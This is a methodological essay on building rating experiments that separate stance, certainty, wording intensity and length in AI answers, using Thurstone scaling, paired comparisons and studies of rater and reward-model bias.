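Communication researchers have tried to vary the force of wording since the 1960s. *Three Language Variables in Communication Research*, by Bradac, Bowers and Courtright, says most of them adopted the definition in John Waite Bowers's 1963 article, *Language intensity, social introversion, and attitude change*. That definition treats intense language as a sign of "the degree to which the speaker's attitude toward a concept deviates from neutrality". More intense wording therefore implies a more extreme position, so intensity and extremity can hardly be independent.

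These researchers' word choices show the same difficulty. Bowers varied about 125 terms in each 1,500-word message, and the intense ones included "lethal" and "devastating". Burgoon and Chase used "poor", "bad" and "very bad", which are three different verdicts. Greenberg inserted "sometimes" or "always", a change that Bradac and colleagues consider closer to probability than to evaluation.

Hamilton (1987), in *The Mediated Impact of Language Intensity on Attitude Change*, wrote two versions of an article in favour of selling heroin legally to addicts. He changed about one word in four and tried to keep the content the same. But existing laws were "completely outdated" in the intense version and only "slightly outdated" in the mild one, and medical authorities agreed "strongly" about heroin's effects in the first but "tentatively" in the second. His word lists also pair "definitely" with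 "probably" and "causes" with "may cause". So readers of the intense version saw larger claims, stated with more certainty, as well as stronger language.

In a pretest, 44 students noticed the difference in certainty. On seven-point scales, their ratings of the two versions differed by 1.15 points for how intense they seemed and 1.11 for how confident, but by only 0.57 for how strong or weak the wording was.

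In the main experiment, with 287 students, intended intensity correlated 0.38 with the intensity readers perceived, but only 0.02 with attitude change. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) Hamilton explains the small effect as a chain in which intense wording made the article seem more intense, readers who found it more intense also found it more coherent, coherence made the writer seem more competent, and competence made the article more persuasive. Multiplying the strengths of the four links gives 0.38 × 0.55 × 0.68 × 0.34 = 0.05. Readers of the intense version also thought slightly less of the writer's character, so forceful wording may have opposing effects on a rating.

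Hamilton suspected that content affects perceived intensity more than word choice does. If he is right, the four-day mandate will seem more forceful than the trial even in plain language, and editing will not make them seem equally forceful.

Bradac and colleagues concluded that intense language helps a message that readers already agree with and hurts one they oppose. If the same holds for ratings, forceful wording alone will raise the scores of strong answers on a rater's own side and lower them on the other, which is the pattern the directional rule predicts. Hamilton disputes the conclusion because he calculated the correlation between intensity and attitude change in several earlier experiments and found it close to zero whatever the audience thought beforehand. The students in his own experiment strongly opposed legal heroin, yet the intense version was not measurably less persuasive.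 His evidence is better, but it concerns persuasion, and an article can fail to change a reader's mind and still annoy her enough to earn a low rating.

Hamilton also tested a theory by Michael Burgoon and colleagues that readers penalise people for using language more or less intense than expected. Burgoon's group thought, for example, that readers expect intense language from men and mild language from women. Hamilton found no sign that readers thought less of writers who broke these supposed norms. The theory may still be worth testing with AI answers, because people who expect an AI to sound measured could give a vividly worded answer a lower rating, whichever side it takes.

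### Being certain and being extreme

Certainty is even easier to mistake for extremity. A resident can be entirely sure that her city should close its centre to cars at weekends but go no further. On a scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for", she may mark the far end because she is so sure, and the researcher will record +3 for a person whose position is +1. Psychologists distinguish other aspects of an attitude that might also push her mark outward. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* mentions intensity, personal meaning, importance and ego involvement as conditions on which theories of attitude change often base their predictions. It is safer to ask raters in separate questions which policy they favour and how sure they are.

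In an answer, hedging may alter the position that readers perceive. Suppose a reader treats a half-certain recommendation as if it lay halfway to the neutral point. With *s* for certainty, from 0 to 1, she perceives the answer at

s × c

This is the discounting formula from the voting research, with the neutral point in place of current policy. At *s* = 0.5, she perceives the mandate at +1.5 instead of +3 and the trial at +0.5 instead of +1. If her own position is +1 and she follows the proximity rule, −(v − c)², the categorical mandate scores −4 and the hedged one −0.25, while the categorical trial scores 0 and the hedged one −0.25. She therefore prefers the hedged version of the mandate, which goes too far for her, and the categorical version of the trial, which matches her position.

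Someone who just likes confident answers would choose the categorical version both times. Researchers can tell these two people apart with the crossed set of eight, but not with a set in which only the mandate is categorical.

### What assertiveness did to error checks and preferences

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found evidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a confident manner affects raters. The AI models they used are long out of date, but their main result concerns the human raters. They asked the models to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, and added an instruction that the raters could not see. In one version, they told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and in another, to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well.

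One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset of responses carefully to estimate the actual number of errors. The table gives the share of responses in which the crowdworkers found a factual error and the share in which the researchers did, leaving out responses that refused the task.

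| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. This is the study's most convincing result because it checks the raters' judgments against a separate count, although the researchers who made that count already had the hypothesis in mind.

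The result on preference is harder to interpret. Perceived assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, and the uncertain responses received the lowest scores. As Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, good responses may seem assertive because they are good. The third group also gave a single score for how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, which makes a link with quality more likely.

Instructing the model to be uncertain also changed the content of its responses. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining responses tended to be shorter. In one example, a model that had to sound uncertain about making sloe gin said it knew little about it and explained how to make regular gin instead. People might rate that response low because it didn't answer the question, rather than because it hedged. None of the tasks involved taking a side, so the study doesn't show whether people would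 mark down a hedged recommendation on the working week.

Hosking and colleagues also saw preliminary signs that training on human preferences increases assertiveness more than quality. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024, extended in March 2025), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025) for the claim that such training can reward confident rhetoric regardless of accuracy. As a remedy, they propose matching two answers for assertiveness before asking people which is better. The same matching would suit a stance experiment equally well.

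### The false curve

If nobody matches the answers, certainty will tend to rise with extremity, and the ratings can then take the shape of a rule that no rater follows. Suppose that raters follow the proximity rule but also like certainty, and that the writer has made each answer one step more certain for every step away from neutral. With *k* for the points a rater adds per step of certainty, her score is

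U = −(v − c)² + k × |c|

where |c| is the distance from the neutral point. On her own side of the scale, the peak is now at v + k/2. The table shows the scores of a rater at +1 for three values of *k*.

| Liking for certainty | c = 0 | c = +1 | c = +2 | c = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Moderate (k = 2) | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Strong (k = 4) | −1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Her view of the policies is the same in every row, but the middle row suggests she wants something stronger than her own position, and the bottom row makes her look like a directional rater.

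Comparing raters with different positions can distinguish a taste for stronger answers from a liking for certainty. A taste for stronger answers moves the peak further for people with stronger views, whereas a liking for certainty moves it by the same *k*/2 for everyone. The liking for certainty also affects people at 0. With *k* = 2, such a rater scores the neutral answer 0 and the answers at −1 and +1 both 1, so her curve dips in the middle and peaks on each side. Neither the proximity rule nor the directional rule predicts that shape.

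Raters who dislike overconfidence create the opposite error. Suppose a directional rater at +1 scores answers as v × c, minus a penalty of 0.25 × c² because the answers become more dogmatic as they move further from 0. She gives the answers at 0, +1, +2 and +3 scores of 0, 0.75, 1 and 0.75. Her scores peak at +2, though she has no objection to a legal mandate and dislikes only how certain the answer sounds in recommending it. The analysis can't correct this error, because the penalty has the same form as the term that bends the curve in Lewis and King's equation. The two merge into a single coefficient, and only answers that vary certainty at a fixed position can separate them.

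### Measuring whether certainty stayed fixed

To prevent this, a researcher has to know how certain each text sounds to readers. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict it automatically. Fourteen people helped score 800 texts for assertiveness, and the researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce the scores. They then took GPT-4's explanations of why various political statements were true or false and had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each, which gave three levels of assertiveness. For the more assertive version, they told GPT-4o to speak like "a confident CEO" while keeping the evidence and roughly the same length.

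In a survey, 467 people in the United States each rated four of these explanations from 0 to 10. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings across all three levels of assertiveness. The correlation was weaker within each level, at 0.35 for the most assertive versions, 0.40 for the originals and 0.04 for the least assertive versions.

The tool is therefore good enough to confirm that a categorical answer sounds more assertive than a hedged one, but it cannot confirm that a hedged answer proposing a trial and a hedged answer proposing a mandate sound equally hedged, which researchers need to know in a rating experiment. Some individual scores also look wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool gave 0.42 to a passage that invokes "the undeniable truth" and calls its opponents' priorities "reckless", but 0.68 to a passage that mostly explains why a figure is hard to verify.

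Even a better predictor of assertiveness would combine rhetorical intensity with certainty, because the survey described assertiveness as how "strongly and confidently" an explanation presents its arguments. A vivid but hedged answer could receive the same score as a plain but categorical one.

A neutral answer, at 0, can be as categorical as one at +3. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a model may assert strongly that there is too little evidence to decide. If a writer hedges only the neutral answer, it differs from its neighbours in certainty as well as position.

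Asking readers directly about each property is more informative than using a combined score. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers can say which policy each answer recommends, how forceful its language is and how certain it sounds. This is a *manipulation check*, which tests whether readers perceive the intended difference and no other. Going from the trial to the mandate should change which policy readers identify but barely change their ratings of force and certainty. If Hamilton was right about content, perceived force will still change somewhat, and the researcher should report by how much.

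### When the bundle is the right treatment

Sometimes an experiment should let all three vary together. A developer choosing between a cautious version of a system and an outspoken one needs to know how people rate the answers each version actually gives. If the outspoken version never hedges when it calls for a mandate, ratings of hedged calls for a mandate are of little use for that decision. These features also vary together in human writing. Bradac and colleagues report that people choose more intense words when they argue for what they believe than when they argue against it.

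The crossed set includes both answers from the bundled comparison, the plain, hedged trial and the vivid, categorical mandate. Suppose raters give the plain, hedged trial 4 points out of 7, and that switching to the mandate lowers the rating by 2 points, vivid wording raises it by 1 and certainty raises it by 2. The vivid, categorical mandate then scores 5. A study with only these two answers would correctly report that raters prefer the stronger one, but inferring that they want a stronger policy would be a mistake, because the vivid, categorical trial would have scored 7.

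A full crossing may not predict ratings in real use well, because its average effect of position usually gives hedged mandates the same weight as categorical ones, even if the system almost never writes a hedged mandate. If the effect of position depends on wording or certainty, the researcher can instead weight each combination by how often it occurs in the system's real answers.

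## Writing answers in calibrated steps from one side to the other

Even if all the answers are equally forceful and certain, a researcher still has to check that their assigned positions, from −3 to +3, are right. Readers may think an answer written for +2 goes as far as one written for +3, or find the supporting answers more radical than the opposing ones. To build a *stance ladder*, a set of answers ordered from strongly for one side to strongly for the other, the researcher has to write each answer to fit a definition of its position and then find out where readers place it.

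### From a question to seven policies

The question "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?" leaves out which streets count as the centre, whether taxis count as private cars, and what limits already exist. People who imagine different cities will place the same answer at different points between the two sides, so the question has to include these facts.

The answers also have to differ in how much they have of a single quantity. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), made this the first condition for any scale of opinions. For Prohibition, he chose the degree of restriction on drinking. The opinion that Prohibition had increased tobacco use therefore had no place on the scale, although it was about Prohibition. If the quantity in the car example is how far the city restricts private cars, an answer that only calls for cheaper buses doesn't belong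 on the ladder either.

An answer at 0 has to favour neither side, which usually means giving the case for each and recommending nothing. Current policy is a poor choice for the neutral point because it may already favour one side. In a city that already closes its centre to cars at weekends, for example, "leave things as they are" is an answer at +1. A compromise is also a poor choice because it still recommends something.

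Thurstone warned that a scale without neutral statements may "break in two parts". He also advised against double-barrelled statements, which make two claims at once, because people tend to find them ambiguous. He allowed them only as neutral statements when nothing better was available. An answer that gives the case for and against has the same structure, so people are likely to disagree more about where it belongs on the scale.

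The researcher can now define each *rung*, or step of the ladder, by what the city would do.

| Rung | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| −3 | Lift every existing limit on cars in the centre |
| −2 | Open the pedestrian streets to cars, but keep the speed and parking limits |
| −1 | Keep the centre open to cars apart from a few pedestrian streets |
| 0 | None; the answer gives the case for and against |
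| +1 | Close the centre to cars at weekends |
| +2 | Close it every day, with exemptions for residents |
| +3 | Ban cars at all hours, permanently |

Definitions like these keep a writer from producing +3 by making +2 sound angrier. They also show that one side may be able to go further from neutral than the other. If the city has few limits today, lifting all of them changes little, while a permanent ban changes a lot, and rewording the answers can't remove that difference. The researcher can drop the permanent ban so that both sides end at a similar distance from neutral, or keep it and record that the scale extends further on one side.

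For each step, she then writes several texts that recommend the same policy in different words and for different reasons, to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of any one text.

### Sorting the texts into piles

A researcher can place the texts between the two sides using Thurstone's *method of equal-appearing intervals*. Thurstone collected opinions from people and from published writing, edited them into a list of 100 to 150 statements, and cut it to between 80 and 100. Two or three hundred people then sorted the statements, printed on cards, into eleven piles that seemed evenly spaced to them. Thurstone labelled only the two end piles and the middle one. The sorters judged where each statement fell between the two sides, and did not say whether they agreed with it.

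A statement's position is the median of the judges' placements, with half below it and half above. Its ambiguity is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those placements.

Judges can sort texts for a seven-rung ladder into seven piles. For example, 40 judges might sort three texts that all recommend the weekend closure and should land at +1. Treating the pile at +1 as running from 0.5 to 1.5, with its placements spread evenly across that range, allows medians between whole numbers.

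| Text | Judges at 0 | At +1 | At +2 | At +3 | Median | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 14 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Text A is fine. The judges placed text B too high. Its policy is the same as text A's, so something in its reasons or wording must make it seem to go further. The writer can look for the phrase responsible and try again. Text C has the best median of the three, but fewer than half of the judges put it at +1, so a researcher who looked only at medians would wrongly keep it.

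Before the sorting, she should decide how far a text's median placement can be from its intended step, for example a quarter of a step. A rewritten text needs new judges, because the old ones know the earlier version. If she drafts many texts and keeps those placed close to their intended steps, a few will have been placed there by luck, so it is worth having a second group of judges place the final set.

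Thurstone also had a test for statements that have the right position but bring in something irrelevant. If two statements share a position on a scale of pacifism but differ greatly in how many people endorse them, people must be responding to something besides the pacifism. The same test works for answers. If raters with similar views score two texts at the same step very differently, the texts differ in more than position. The researcher should make this comparison in a pilot, because dropping texts after seeing the main results would let her produce almost any curve she likes.

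### Judges from both sides

The method assumes that judges' own opinions don't affect where they put a statement. Thurstone proposed testing this by building the same scale twice, once with judges from each side of the issue. Hinckley ran such a test in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale* (1932), using 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. Three groups sorted the statements: white students prejudiced against Black people, white students favourable to them, and Black students.

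The positions from the two white groups correlated at 0.98, and those from the prejudiced white students and the Black students at 0.935. But a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation, which would still be 1 if the only difference were that one group placed every statement a whole pile higher. Hinckley found a small shift of this kind, with the prejudiced students placing statements on average 0.27 of a pile further toward the favourable end than the other white students did.

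Hinckley also discarded anyone who put 30 or more statements in one pile, assuming they had sorted carelessly. This bunching was especially common among the Black students, who had the most at stake. Someone who finds many forms of discrimination equally unacceptable might well put them all in one pile after careful thought. The rule may therefore have removed the judges whose opinions most affected their sorting, which would make the agreement look stronger than it was. A safer way to catch careless judges is to include one text twice and check that each judge puts both copies in about the same place.

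The psychologist Muzafer Sherif argued in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* (1960) that people's attitudes can affect how they group items even when they agree on the order. A committed motorist and a cyclist would both say that the permanent ban goes further than the weekend closure, but the motorist might see the two as nearly the same attack on drivers, while the cyclist sees a wide gap between them.

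Researchers building a ladder should therefore use equal numbers of judges from both sides and calculate each side's medians separately. Suppose text C had 20 judges from each side. Of those who want fewer cars, 12 put it at 0 and 8 at +1. Of those who want more, 8 put it at +1 and 12 at +2. The two medians are 0.33 and 1.67, so the combined median of 1.00 in the table doesn't represent either group.

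The judges should not be the people who later rate the answers. Raters would tend to place answers they like closer to their own views, the same projection problem as in the election surveys, and this would make them seem to reward closeness.

### Comparing answers two at a time

Some people find it hard to sort texts into evenly spaced piles, but they can usually say which of two answers goes further. Thurstone saw that the way judges split on such choices also indicates how far apart the two are. If 90% of judges say that statement *a* is more militaristic than *b*, but only 60% say it is more militaristic than *c*, then *a* must be closer to *c* than to *b*.

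The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, turns these percentages into positions. If answers *i* and *j* have positions *z* on a common scale, the probability that a judge says *i* goes further is

P(i over j) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

Solving for the distance gives

z_i − z_j = ln( P / (1 − P) )

With Thurstone's percentages, *a* is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 units above *b* and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 units above *c*. That puts *c* 1.79 units above *b*, so the model predicts that 86% of judges will say *c* is more militaristic than *b*. The researcher can test this prediction by asking them.

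Distances on this scale depend on how often judges disagree, so the more clearly two steps differ, the less precisely direct comparisons can measure the distance between them. Almost everyone will say that a permanent ban goes further than a weekend closure. If 99% say so, the distance is 4.6 units, and if 99.9% do, it is 6.9. If all of them do, the formula gives no finite distance. Adding texts that fall between the two steps can make the distance measurable, because judges will disagree about some of the new pairs.

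Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, ranked 100 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* using 934 of the 4,950 possible pairs. About a third of these pairs matched arguments that AI models had scored similarly, and the rest matched arguments from different parts of the scale. Crowdworkers judged which argument in a pair was more left-wing in one task and which was more right-wing in another. The two rankings agreed at 0.889 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Asking in both directions is a simple precaution for a ladder of written answers too, in case "goes further in restricting cars" draws different judgements from "goes further in allowing them".

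### Working backwards from a formula

Artiga González and Granic, whose text-only candidates were discussed with the voting research, calculated the positions of their texts before anyone read them. They used the codebook of the Manifesto Project, whose coders classify statements in party manifestos as left, right or neutral. Political scientists have formulas that convert the counts of these statements into a position. Artiga González and Granic chose the positions first, then assembled statements that would produce them under these formulas.

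With *R* right statements, *L* left statements and *S* statements in all, the three formulas are

raw score = (R − L) / S

conditional score = (R − L) / (R + L)

logit score = ln( (R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5) )

Their left-wing candidate made three left statements, one neutral and one right, which scored −0.4, −0.5 and −0.85 on the three formulas. With five statements, the logit score ranges from −2.40 to 2.40, since ln(5.5/0.5) = 2.40, so −0.85 is 35% of the way from the centre to the left end. That is 3.23 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). The right-wing candidate was the mirror image, at 6.77, and a centrist with five neutral statements was at 5. The conditional formula gives no score for this centrist because it divides zero by zero.

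The researchers recruited 401 people online in the United States in late 2017. Participants read the statements of candidates A, B and C and rated each candidate on a thermometer from 0 to 100. The favourite then dropped out of the race, and participants voted for one of the other two. They also placed themselves and the candidates on the scale from 0 to 10.

| Candidate | Position by the logit formula | Average placement | Gap |
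|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.23 | 3.47 | 0.24 |
| Centrist | 5.00 | 4.33 | 0.67 |
| Right | 6.77 | 6.89 | 0.12 |

The mean gap is 0.34 points on this 11-point scale, which is impressive for five short statements. But it measures the accuracy of the average placement, and individual readers may have been much further off. If half of them had put the centrist at 1 and half at 9, the average would still have been 5, the correct position.

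The centrist had the largest gap. Artiga González and Granic speculate that, with Donald Trump as president, participants may have read centrist positions as opposition to him and therefore as leftist. The centrist's average placement was 2.56 points from the right-wing candidate's but only 0.86 points from the left-wing candidate's.

A ladder with this fault would give misleading ratings. Suppose that raters prefer neutrality and score each answer at −c², where c is its distance from the centrist text. They would take 0.7 points off the left answer and 6.6 off the right one, and so appear to favor the left. The researcher therefore has to check the distances from the neutral text to the rungs on each side. Measured from the printed midpoint of 5, the two candidates seem almost balanced, at 1.53 and 1.89 points, so checking only against the midpoint would not have revealed the problem.

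In the vote, at least 70% of participants chose the candidate whose calculated position was closer to their own. The lowest share came from the main version, with 204 people, using the logit formula. In a second version, 89 people voted about a week after placing themselves, and the share reached almost 79% with the raw formula. A third version, with 100 people, replaced sliders with boxes for typing numbers, because a slider resembles a line and might prompt people to think in distances. People with more political experience, measured by past voting or membership of a political platform, chose the closer candidate about 11 or 12 percentage points more often.

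Removing the favourite forced people to compare candidates they liked less, but it also made the vote a weak test of the proximity rule. Take a voter at 4.5, just left of the centre. The proximity and directional rules disagree about her choice between the left candidate and the centrist, because the centrist is closer and the left candidate is more strongly on her side. But one of those two is her favourite under either rule, so she never chooses between them. Both rules favour the left candidate over the right one if the centrist drops out, and the centrist over the right one if the left candidate drops out. The 70% result shows that people can find positions in plain text and vote accordingly, but it is not evidence against the directional rule.

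The left candidate's 3.23 also reflects the proportion of left statements, whatever each one proposes, rather than a position on a single question. An AI answer that gives three reasons for restricting cars and one against doesn't necessarily recommend a weekend closure. The logit score also grows with length, from 2.40 for five statements on one side to 3.04 for ten. For a series of answers to one question, it is better to define each step by the policy it recommends and have judges rate where each answer falls.

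### Language models as writers

A language model can draft dozens of texts that fit a definition in minutes, but they may not match the assigned step. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write left-leaning and right-leaning opinions on the same events. For one set of 900, they told it to argue from the facts supplied and reveal nothing about the speaker. Two people checked ten of these opinions and recognised the intended side every time.

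A second set gave the speaker a political persona, and the model sometimes had to argue against the persona's usual views. One published example was meant to be a right-leaning opinion on parental leave from someone on the left. But it tells of a cousin who had to beg her employer for flexibility and ends by asking whether it is time to make paid leave a right, which is the left-leaning position. The checkers' reported figures for this set cover whether the text invented facts and whether it suited the persona, so they wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

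Each text in a ladder must have the right strength as well as the right side, because the texts for +1 and +3 are on the same side. Giving the model the exact policy from the definition helps, as does asking a person who hasn't seen the assignment what each draft recommends.

### Language models as judges of position

Political scientists call placing texts on an ideological axis *text scaling*, and they have many programs for it. *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable* (2026) covers 17 algorithms and how sensitive they are to their settings. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, write that manifestos are too long for many models to process in one piece. AI answers are short enough to avoid this problem.

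The simplest method is to ask a chatbot to score a text's political position. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to score a tweet or sentence from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and averaged the sentence scores for longer texts. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with placements by experts and crowdworkers and with positions based on senators' votes.

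Even a correlation that high may not be sufficient for building a ladder, because a judge can reach it without telling apart the steps on each side. Suppose a judge can tell only which side an answer takes, and gives −1 to every answer against, 0 to the neutral one and +1 to every answer in favour. On a ladder from −3 to +3, these scores have a correlation of 0.93 with the true positions, even though the judge doesn't distinguish a weekend closure from a permanent ban. Le Mens and Gallego also ran a more relevant test, comparing texts within each party, and the best models still captured differences. A researcher should calculate the agreement separately for each side of her ladder.

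Averaging sentence scores can misplace answers too. Suppose an answer concedes that shops may lose customers, which the model scores as −1, and then recommends a permanent ban, which it scores as +3. The average is +1, the same as for the weekend closure. The model should instead classify the whole answer by the policy that the answer recommends.

Models order texts fairly similarly to people. Robinson and colleagues had 22 models score the *Question Time* arguments one at a time, then compared the models' rankings with the human ranking. Agreement was between 0.52 and 0.80 for single models and about 0.80 for groups of models, compared with 0.889 between the two human rankings.

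Measuring how far apart texts are is harder than ranking them. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that models asked for a score from 1 to 9 tend to use only a few of the numbers. Llama 3.3 70B scored most of a set of campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity. Its ranking correlated with the human ranking almost as well as Qwen 2.5 72B's did (0.89 against 0.91), but its typical error in the scores was more than twice as large (0.29 against 0.13).

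Licht and colleagues reduced this bunching by averaging the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a model gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 7, the text scores 7.6. This does little for a model that puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama did. Asking models to compare texts in pairs didn't generally work better than the weighted scores, although people are usually more reliable when they compare pairs.

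Fu and colleagues used a panel of three models to score the political stance of AI responses from −10 to +10. They then had three people rate 100 of the responses from −3 to +3. The panel's average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.626, so a linear fit using the panel's scores would explain about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The 100 responses came from the condition in which the three models agreed least, so the panel may match human ratings more closely in other conditions.

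An example from Fu and colleagues shows how a panel could misplace answers on a ladder. A response about air-quality rules calls them well-intentioned, worries about the burden on small firms, and suggests that perhaps "a more balanced approach could be explored". The panel gave this hedged request for balance +8.5, which would be about +2.6 on a scale from −3 to +3, close to the end of the ladder. Fu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far responses moved between conditions, and a constant bias in the panel cancels out of those differences, but it would distort a ladder, which depends on the positions themselves. They also acknowledge that the panel's scale may be asymmetric between left and right.

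Newer or larger models may judge better, but a ladder has so few texts that there is little reason to rely on them. Le Mens and Gallego paid £1,626 for crowdworkers to rate 900 tweets about 20 times each, and calculated that GPT-4 would have cost $1.50. At the crowdworkers' rate, 21 texts would cost about £38, or a few times that if they were longer than a tweet. Models are useful for throwing out bad drafts early, and people can then place the rest.

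### What each conclusion needs from the ladder

How much of this calibration is necessary depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To show that ratings rise and then fall, she only needs to have the answers in the right order. An error in the order can create or remove a peak, but an error in the spacing between steps can only move one. Suppose a directional rater scores the answers at 0, +1, +2 and +3 as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the researcher has swapped the labels of the last two. In label order, the scores are now 0, 1, 3 and 2, which looks like a peak at +2.

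Researchers need to place raters and answers on the same scale to tell where ratings peak relative to the rater's own view. Suppose readers place the text labelled +2 at +1 and the text labelled +1 at +0.5. The labels are in the right order, but a rater whose own view is at +1 and who prefers answers close to it will rate the text labelled +2 highest. She will then seem to want an answer twice as far from neutral as her own view.

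Thurstone measured people with the statements on his scale, either by averaging the positions of those they endorsed or by asking which one came closest to their own view. In a rating study, researchers can ask each rater which of the one-line policies in the table of rungs she favours. They should ask before she reads any answers, because afterwards she may just name the policy of the answer she liked best. If the judges sort these policies together with the full texts, both will be on the same scale.

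Fitting a quadratic curve, such as Lewis and King's equation, also requires the right distances between rungs. Suppose that readers place the answers labelled 0, +1, +2 and +3 at 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. A directional rater at +1, who scores each answer by v × c, gives them 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. If a researcher uses the labels as c, the curve 1.75c − 0.25c² fits these scores exactly. The coefficient *bc* is 0.25 when it should be 0, and the equation puts the rater's peak at +3.5, though she has no peak. A researcher who looked only at the order of her scores would avoid this mistake, because the scores never fall.

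If she enters the judges' medians in place of the labels, the scores lie on a straight line again. But those medians depend on what the judges consider an equal step, and Thurstone and Ernest Chave wrote in *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929) that they were not sure the method was theoretically correct. So it is worth fitting the curve twice, once with positions from the piles and once with positions from paired comparisons, where the judges disagreed enough to give them. If *bc* is clearly above zero with one set and close to zero with the other, the curve may bend because of how the ladder is spaced.

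## Controlling length, elaboration and argument quality

Even when judges place every text at its intended position, the texts can differ in three other ways that affect ratings. *Length* is the word count. *Elaboration* is the number of reasons, facts and sources, which can stay the same while the word count doubles. *Argument quality* is how well the reasons support the recommendation. All three tend to change with position, so a researcher who ignores them can conclude that people prefer moderate answers when they actually prefer thorough ones.

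### Why position changes the amount of text

If the neutral answer on the car ladder gives three reasons for each side, it has six in all, plus the caveats that keep them in balance. An answer that recommends a permanent ban needs reasons for only one side, so the writer can include three, to match the neutral answer's reasons per side, or six, to match its total. An answer with three reasons gives a curious reader less than the neutral answer does, while one with six makes a much fuller case for its side than the neutral answer makes for either.

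Writers may make strong answers shorter or more detailed without noticing. Someone who thinks a strong answer should be blunt will write a short one, while someone who thinks it should make a thorough case will include many statistics.

Argument quality also changes with the strength of the position. Writers tend to use their best reasons first, so the sixth reason for a ban is probably weaker than the third. The available evidence also depends on the policy. If other cities have tried weekend closures but none has tried a permanent ban, the mild answer can cite results, while the strong one has to rely on predictions, however well it is edited.

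### How word counts can create a peak

Suppose that raters add 0.5 points per 100 words, regardless of content. The neutral answer has 220 words and the answer favoring a permanent ban has 120, so length alone lowers the latter's score by 0.5 points relative to the neutral one. The table shows the scores given by a resident who, apart from length, adds 0.2 points for each step in strength on her own side.

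| Answer | Words | Score at equal length | Effect of length | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| +1 | 210 | 4.20 | −0.05 | 4.15 |
| +2 | 190 | 4.40 | −0.15 | 4.25 |
| +3 | 120 | 4.60 | −0.50 | 4.10 |

Her observed scores peak at +2, although she would like the permanent ban best if it were as long as the others.

The peak appears because the word count falls unevenly. If it fell by 33 words at every step, she would subtract 0.17 points per step for the shorter length and add 0.2 for the greater strength, so her scores would still rise, but more slowly. A resident who added less than 0.17 points per step for strength would then rate the neutral answer highest and seem to want no side taken.

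Adding more evidence has the opposite effect. If the ban answer is 320 words long, its length raises its score by 0.5 points relative to the neutral answer, which can hide a real drop in ratings.

### How much raters like length

The figure of 0.5 points is invented, and the real one may be smaller. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed human preference data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. That average could still hide larger effects if people favour answers with useful extra text and mark down those with padding.

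People don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from human comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Since the set contains only such cases, it doesn't show how common they are.

Longer answers are often more complete, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two comparisons to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. The first pairs an answer with an expanded version that is no better, and the second pairs a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that only likes length will choose the longer text both times, while a judge that likes completeness will choose it only in the second comparison. Of the five AI models used as judges, three favoured the expanded versions. Claude slightly favoured the originals but still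 picked the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. A researcher could give human raters the same two comparisons in a pilot to learn how much padding and content each affect their ratings.

Using a reward model to score the texts for quality instead would be risky, because a researcher would have to test the particular model to know which way its length bias runs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordy correct one of about 477. A model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy, and none of the five did. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data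 to remove a bias towards verbosity, penalised wordy answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Holding length fixed, crossing it or adjusting for it

The most direct remedy is to give every answer the same length and number of reasons, say 160 words and four reasons. The neutral answer then gives two reasons for each side, while the answer supporting a ban gives four for the ban. This removes length as an explanation, but it makes the texts less like real answers, because the writer has to compress the neutral one and may have to pad the one supporting a ban. The results also apply only to answers of about 160 words.

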